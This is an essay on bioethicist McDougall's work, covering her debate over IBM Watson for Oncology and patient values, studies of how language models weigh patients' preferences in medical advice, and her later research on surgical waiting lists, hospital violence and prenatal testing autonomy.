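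McDougall's argument doesn't depend on the label, since a printed table that listed treatments by survival would have the same fault. Di Nucci was right that people oversold Watson, but calling it "machine learning" oversold it too, given how much of its advice came from doctors in New York. A year later, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) used Watson as their case study of medical AI in *Ethics of medical AI*.

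Di Nucci also argued that McDougall had underestimated personalised medicine. He agreed that Watson must take account of patients' values, but thought machine learning and large amounts of data made it particularly well suited to do so, and certainly better suited than overworked oncologists. He added that a general argument about AI should not depend on one version of one company's product.

Here the two writers mostly agree. McDougall had written that Watson "currently" ranked treatments by a generic value, and had spent much of her paper on how a better system could respond to individuals. Di Nucci seems too confident that more data would produce such a system. Genetic data and past results can help to predict how a tumour will respond to a drug, but not how much a particular patient minds nausea. Someone has to ask the patient, or guess from what similar people have wanted, and Watson's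 computing power would not have led IBM to include the question.

His strongest objection was that Watson only gives advice. The doctor and patient still make the decision, and respect for autonomy requires patients to take part in it, not in preparing the evidence for it. He noted that human doctors also rank options for patients, and can pressure them in doing so. He hoped that the supposed neutrality of algorithms would reduce this problem.

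The distinction between evidence and decisions is sound, but a ranking is not purely evidence. "Treatment A gives six more months" is evidence, while "Treatment A is recommended" also requires a view about whether those months are worth the side effects. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) makes this point about Watson's three categories, since chemotherapy regimens trade length of life against comfort differently. Di Nucci's view therefore works for a system that supplies figures without ranking the treatments, but Watson ranked them.

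Di Nucci and colleagues later softened the distinction. They still thought that Watson's official role was to support decisions, but they recognised that hospitals could give it anything from very little influence to full control. They also noticed that IBM hinted at more than support when it promised in its marketing that experts could "focus on what they do best", which was to deliver care.

Some ethicists would now go further and have clinicians defer to an AI system when they disagree with it, because it may draw on more knowledge than they have. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise this position in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, partly because it could lead doctors to rely too heavily on the system. A doctor who followed this rule would adopt the system's advice as the decision, along with any values built into the system.

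Di Nucci was right that people worry about a practice only once a machine takes it over. McDougall had acknowledged that human doctors often fall short of shared decision making, but said that designers of new technology should aim higher. The scale is also different, because an oncologist who cares too much about survival affects his or her own patients, whereas hospitals in several countries tried out Watson, which incorporated the judgements of one New York hospital.

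Di Nucci ended with his own worry that if Watson's calculations included the patient's point of view, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical, and doctors could not then responsibly base shared decision making on it. This would be a danger if the software guessed a patient's values and combined them with the medical facts in a single score. But the designers could keep the two separate. In the invented example, the screen could show the months for each treatment and a note that A is better only for patients who put *w* above a quarter, so the doctor could see what the patient's values had changed.

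Watson left values out and was still not transparent. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) had already described it as a black box. McDougall had asked for values to be explicit, and a ranking with explicit values would be easier to understand than one whose values are unstated.

### Measuring whether treatment fits the patient

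The dispute between McDougall and Di Nucci was partly about facts that neither of them had. Researchers had mainly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, covers 26 studies of the system and reports agreement with hospital teams ranging from 23% to 96%. Even the high figures call for caution, because in two early studies that Di Nucci and colleagues examined, researchers counted agreement whenever the doctors' choice was in Watson's green or amber group. A computer and a doctor can also agree on a treatment that the patient would not want.

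In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2022), the Ghent University philosophers Debrabander and Mertes proposed a more relevant measure, value-congruence, which is the match between what patients care about and the treatment they receive. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, such as leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. Researchers could ask patients about their values, record their treatments, and compare clinics that do and don't use the software. Congruence should not fall when doctors use Watson if Di Nucci is right that discussing values after the ranking is enough. If McDougall is right, patients like the one who prefers B should receive A more often.

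The researchers would have to ask patients about their values before anyone sees the ranking, because a recommendation may change what patients say they want. Congruence also leaves out part of what McDougall cared about, since a doctor who correctly guessed a patient's wishes without consulting her would score well even though this is not shared decision making.

Debrabander and Mertes also made the idea of autonomy more precise, using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns how people reach their decisions, and practical autonomy, which concerns their ability to act on them. They argued that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. McDougall's complaint about the ranked list mainly concerns decisional autonomy. Finally, they connected value-flexible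 design to the older method of value sensitive design. They took the concepts from Pugh's account, used value-congruence as the empirical test, and identified technical options for building autonomy into Watson. On this view, value-flexible AI does not need a separate method.

### What happened to Watson, and tests of newer systems

By then IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology, according to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021) in *The New York Times*. A related project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already closed after four years and $62 million, partly because Watson had trouble interpreting doctors' notes. In January 2022 IBM announced the sale of its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, according to AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022). Lohr attributes the failure to immature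 technology and overambitious marketing, so his account does little to settle whether McDougall was right about values.

Language models have since made one part of her proposal easy, because a doctor or patient can type in what the patient wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether this changes the advice from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in two cases, a patient having chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each model received each case once with no stated preferences and then with twelve different statements, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

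The patient's values appeared in every response from all four models, but the models' ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift (the paper's figure of 3% to 7% is an arithmetic error). Where Basu had predicted a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, and Gemini 3 Pro's did 62.5% of the time. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make its ratings more responsive.

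A small shift is not always a fault, since some chest pain needs the same tests whatever the patient's outlook. The study also used only two cases, and no clinician checked the models' ratings. The runs without stated preferences best support McDougall, because GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness in them, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0. If a patient says nothing about values, the default therefore depends on which company's model the hospital uses.

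Two months later, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) published a larger test, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and doctors reviewed them all. Each dilemma includes the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative and two reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them leave. The researchers put every case to 12 models ten times and to 25 American doctors once.

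The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. Eight models were within the range of individual doctors, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave autonomy only 6% to 13%. These percentages are rough because they depend on which values the researchers thought each option served. When other doctors relabelled the options, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the doctors, so the gap seems fairly reliable.

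Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the value-laden sentences in each case. Three models switched their recommendations less than 9% of the time when they changed only the wording, but 23% of the time when they reversed the values. The models were therefore responding to the values as well as to the phrasing. Most recommendations stayed the same even after a reversal, and some should have, since a patient's wishes are only one consideration in these cases.

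In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The models nearly always repeated their own recommendations, even in cases that divided the doctors. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can go to another, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same advice.

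## Research and public questions since 2020

McDougall seems to have stopped writing about medical AI after her reply to Di Nucci in June 2019. Her University of Melbourne staff page shows eleven publications, ten of them from 2026, and four grants and contracts. None has AI in its title. The page shows only a small part of her output, so she may have published a later paper on AI, but her recent work is mostly about hospitals and reproduction.

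She also rose two academic ranks. Project TARGeT, a research team she had joined, still listed her as "Dr" in its June 2020 blog post *Introducing TARGeT* (2020), which gave three of her colleagues the title of professor. She was an associate professor by May 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Austin Health (CEADS) Unit May Newsletter 2024* (2024), and has since become Professor in Health Ethics. As an associate professor she belonged to the Melbourne School of Population and Global Health and the Department of Surgery. Her staff page now lists the Melbourne School of Public Health, which appears to be the same school renamed.

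McDougall works in a surgery department, which is unusual for an ethicist, but the department helps to fund a clinical ethics unit at Austin Health, a Melbourne hospital network. She is a consultant clinical ethicist there, according to the Melbourne Clinical Ethics Group's *About Us* page. The group, made up of McDougall, Gillam and Delany, advises clinicians and health services that have no ethicist of their own. She also co-founded the Australasian Clinical Ethics Network.

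### Who waits for surgery

McDougall told a University of Melbourne interviewer that she had combined interviews with ethical analysis ever since her PhD. A study of surgical waiting lists at Austin Health shows how she and her colleagues move from the interviews to the analysis.

"Elective" operations are medically necessary, but hospitals can plan them in advance. In the state of Victoria, doctors assign each public patient to one of three urgency categories, for surgery within 30, 90 or 365 days. Within a category, the hospital should next treat whoever has waited longest, a rule called treatment in turn. The pandemic strained this system because Victoria restricted elective surgery for 150 days. Between January 2019 and January 2022, the number of people on the state's waiting lists rose from 43,073 to 83,341, and their average wait rose from 99 to 212 days.

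Surgical staff began asking the ethics unit for advice, for instance on how open to be with patients who might wait for years. The unit first reviewed the literature. Feldman, Hall and colleagues, including McDougall, screened 110 publications and included eleven (*Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists*, 2025). They used a method McDougall had described in 2015, in which reviewers look for the key ideas on an ethical question rather than try to collect every paper. The publications mostly covered how a health system should rank patients, with agreement that the system should be fair and do the most good for the population. They contained little about what an individual surgeon or nurse should do.

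The unit then spoke with eighteen staff in October and November 2023, including surgeons, liaison nurses, physiotherapists and managers. McDougall, Feldman and colleagues (2026) report these conversations in *Attending to the micro in resource prioritisation*. Sharon Feldman, a clinical ethicist, and Katheryn Hall, a research nurse, led the conversations, which lasted 51 minutes on average. After each one, the researchers noted the ethical problems it had raised, and they gradually placed all of them on a single map of the patient's path to surgery.

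| Stage | One problem that staff described |
|---|---|
| A GP refers the patient | Some GPs write to several hospitals at once to get their patient seen sooner |
| The hospital sorts referrals | Some patients pay to see a surgeon privately, then join the public list for the operation |
| A surgeon assesses the patient | Surgeons use the urgency categories in different ways |
| The patient consents | It is hard to predict, and to explain, how an operation will change someone's life |
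| The patient waits | A patient can get worse without the people who manage the list finding out |
| The hospital sets a date | Patients who ring often may get earlier dates than those who don't |

The urgency categories show how good intentions can make a list less fair. Some doctors avoided category 3 to make sure their patients got an operation at all. This made category 2 larger, and staff then had to rank the patients within it. Some invented subcategories such as 2.5, which state policy advises against. A surgeon who avoids category 3 helps their own patient, but once enough surgeons do it, category 2 no longer separates the patients who need surgery sooner from the rest.

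Patients were also treated out of turn for reasons unrelated to anyone's choices. Patients with several illnesses have to go to the main hospital in case they need intensive care, and waits there are longer, partly because emergencies also need the operating theatres. Healthier patients can use a lower-risk centre with shorter waits. Government targets also distorted the order. One staff member described a patient with a broken ankle lying in a hospital bed for three days because the hospital could not cancel all its elective cases.

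Doctors usually learn that their duty is to the patient in front of them, and that somebody else decides how to share out scarce resources. McDougall and her co-authors see good reason for this division, because decisions made away from the bedside tend to be fairer. But they argue that it does not describe surgery, where every operation uses theatre time that another patient was waiting for. The point about theatre time is fairly obvious, but the eighteen interviews add evidence that staff know it and that some feel they make these decisions alone.

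The guidance came from values that the researchers found in the staff's accounts:

- *Informed consent.* Patients should get a realistic estimate of the wait, and staff should watch how they present risks. A 10% risk of complications sounds worse than a 90% chance of none.
- *Benefit to the whole person.* Staff should ask what the patient hopes for and whether surgery is likely to achieve it, since a technically successful operation may still leave someone unable to live at home.
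- *Less harm from waiting.* Hospitals should call patients regularly to check on them and give each patient a main contact.
- *Consistency within teams.* Colleagues should agree, for example, on whether it counts that a patient is a family's only earner.

The second item resembles what McDougall had wanted value-flexible AI to do, except that here a doctor asks the questions. The researchers checked the framework with the staff they had interviewed.

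Feldman and colleagues claim that caring for individual patients in these ways directly benefits the whole population. Sometimes it does. A patient who learns that surgery probably won't get her home again may decline it, and her place goes to someone else. But if a team moves a patient up the waiting list because his family depends on his wages, someone else waits longer, as the 2026 paper makes clear. Consistency does not remove this conflict, because a team can apply a bad rule consistently. The framework is a useful checklist for conversations with patients, but it helps much less with choosing between two patients.

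As with any attempt to get ethical guidance from interviews, the study also cannot show that a value is right just because staff hold it. Feldman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by claiming only to clarify values that people already accept. But then it matters whom they asked, and they acknowledge that they asked no patients. Patients might well have had views on whether they want to know that an operation may never happen, or on whether it is fair to favour a parent over a single person. The staff all came from one hospital network, and many already knew the researchers. The researchers report that the map prompted a lot of discussion in the hospital, but give no evidence yet that it changed how anyone ran the lists.

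### Violence, visitors and teaching

Staff also face patients and relatives who threaten or attack them. McDougall received a grant in 2023 for teaching professionals how to respond, and a contract in 2024 to develop a framework for the ethical decisions involved. In the first issue of the Austin Health ethics newsletter, she discussed how staff balance their values against their safety in the moment. *Responding Ethically to Violence From Patients and Families in the Hospital Emergency Department* appeared in *Bioethics* in 2026. Violence, like the waiting lists, creates a double obligation. A nurse owes care to a confused man who hits her, but she must also consider her own safety and that of everyone else in the room.

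Visitor restrictions are another such case, since a rule that protects a ward from infection can leave a patient alone. McDougall worked on these restrictions with clinicians and other ethicists. She told the University of Melbourne interviewer that they were asking what features an ethical policy would have and how a hospital could look after everyone affected as far as possible.

Two further papers from 2026 concern clinical ethics itself. One is a review of research on how people reason about ethics in practice, and the other proposes a model for giving clinical ethics more influence over whole organisations. The waiting-list project had already moved in that direction, starting with questions from individual clinicians and ending with advice for team leaders.

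McDougall teaches ethics in Melbourne's Master of Public Health. She tells students that how they discuss an ethical question matters as much as what they decide, because someone in the room may have experienced something related to it. She wants classes to be "rigorous and robust with ideas but gentle with each other".

### Reproductive autonomy and prenatal tests

McDougall returned to the ethics of reproduction as one of five chief investigators on Project TARGeT, led by the bioethicist Ainsley Newson at the University of Sydney. The project examined the growing number of genetic tests that clinics offer in pregnancy. It was based on the view that clinics offered these tests in too individualistic a setting, which played down the problems that more information and choice can cause. According to the official grant record, the Australian Research Council's *Reproductive Autonomy in the Genomic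 Age* (2024), the project received A$279,363 and ran from March 2021 to December 2024.

The main result appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2025, with Isabella Holmes as first author and McDougall as one of her four co-authors. Clinics usually treat reproductive autonomy as informed consent, in which staff explain the test and the patient accepts or declines it. Holmes and her co-authors thought this was not enough, because a test can produce a great deal of data without giving a pregnant woman any knowledge she can act on. In that case, testing for more conditions does not make her more autonomous.

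The genetic counsellor Robert Resta summarised the four parts of their alternative in The DNA Exchange's *Justifying Preimplantation Polygenic Embryo Screening*. First, the quality of the options matters more than their number. Second, autonomy is relational, meaning that family, money and social expectations affect what a person can really choose. Third, autonomy depends on institutions, such as affordable health care. Fourth, autonomy is "weakly substantive", a term philosophers use for accounts that require more than careful reasoning but don't require any particular decision. In Resta's version, people should choose by their own values and not just follow powerful social norms about what to want.

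The journal published a set of commentaries alongside the article. Nov-Klaiman, Raz and Horn (2025), in *Expanded Prenatal Genomic Testing*, agreed with most of the article but thought it described social pressure from only one side. Holmes and her co-authors had worried about women who feel that responsible parents take every test. In Germany, where the history of eugenics has made people cautious, the pressure often goes the other way. Access to testing is restricted, and women who consider ending a pregnancy may be accused of judging disabled lives to be worth less, or of failing in a parent's duty to accept any child.

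This fits easily into a relational account, which can include pressure in either direction. It is harder to reconcile with McDougall's early work, which treated acceptance as a parental virtue. She never claimed that this virtue ruled out every termination, but the German example shows that when a whole society holds parents to such an ideal, a woman may continue a pregnancy from fear of condemnation, a motive that has little to do with virtue.

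Nov-Klaiman and her co-authors also questioned the contrast between quality and quantity. New drugs have greatly improved the health of many people with cystic fibrosis, and early studies suggest that they may help before birth. Doctors can treat an affected fetus only if a test has found the condition, so adding cystic fibrosis to a panel of tests benefits parents even though it lengthens the panel. The example supports Holmes's view that a good option is one people can act on, but it also means that a test's quality can change when a new treatment appears. The commentators also noted that a treatment raises the question of whether parents would have a duty to test.

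Nov-Klaiman and colleagues' last objection concerned uncertain results. They thought that someone who understands that a finding may mean nothing could still exercise genuine autonomy in weighing the risks and deciding, even to end the pregnancy. They are surely right, as people make most serious medical decisions without certainty. But they specified careful counselling, which will be harder to provide as tests report on more conditions.

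In the next commentary, the legal scholar Johnny Sakr welcomed the move away from what he called a "thin" model of autonomy, in which respecting people only means giving them as much information as possible. He wanted the account to recognise the value of prenatal life, and the law to protect people who choose to continue a pregnancy. Legal protection follows naturally from a concern with pressure, but the value of prenatal life is a separate moral claim that a theory of the pregnant woman's autonomy does not have to include. Holmes, McDougall and their co-authors published a response to the commentaries in 2026.

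Resta applied the account to a harder case, that of companies that now screen IVF embryos for traits such as height, eye colour and IQ, using scores that add up the small effects of many genes. Those companies defend the service by appealing to parents' autonomy, and The DNA Exchange conceded that the usual idea of autonomy offers little reason to object. Resta thought the newer account did better. For example, it gives reasons to prefer advice from counsellors who don't work for the company, and to check whether parents want a taller child or merely feel that they ought to want one.

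These are good questions, but a rich couple could answer all of them well. They might have independent advice, understand how weak the predictions are, feel no particular pressure and still want the embryo with the highest score. The account would then give no grounds for objecting to how they chose. Even a demanding theory of autonomy is not designed to settle whether they should want such a child, which is the kind of question McDougall asked in 2005.
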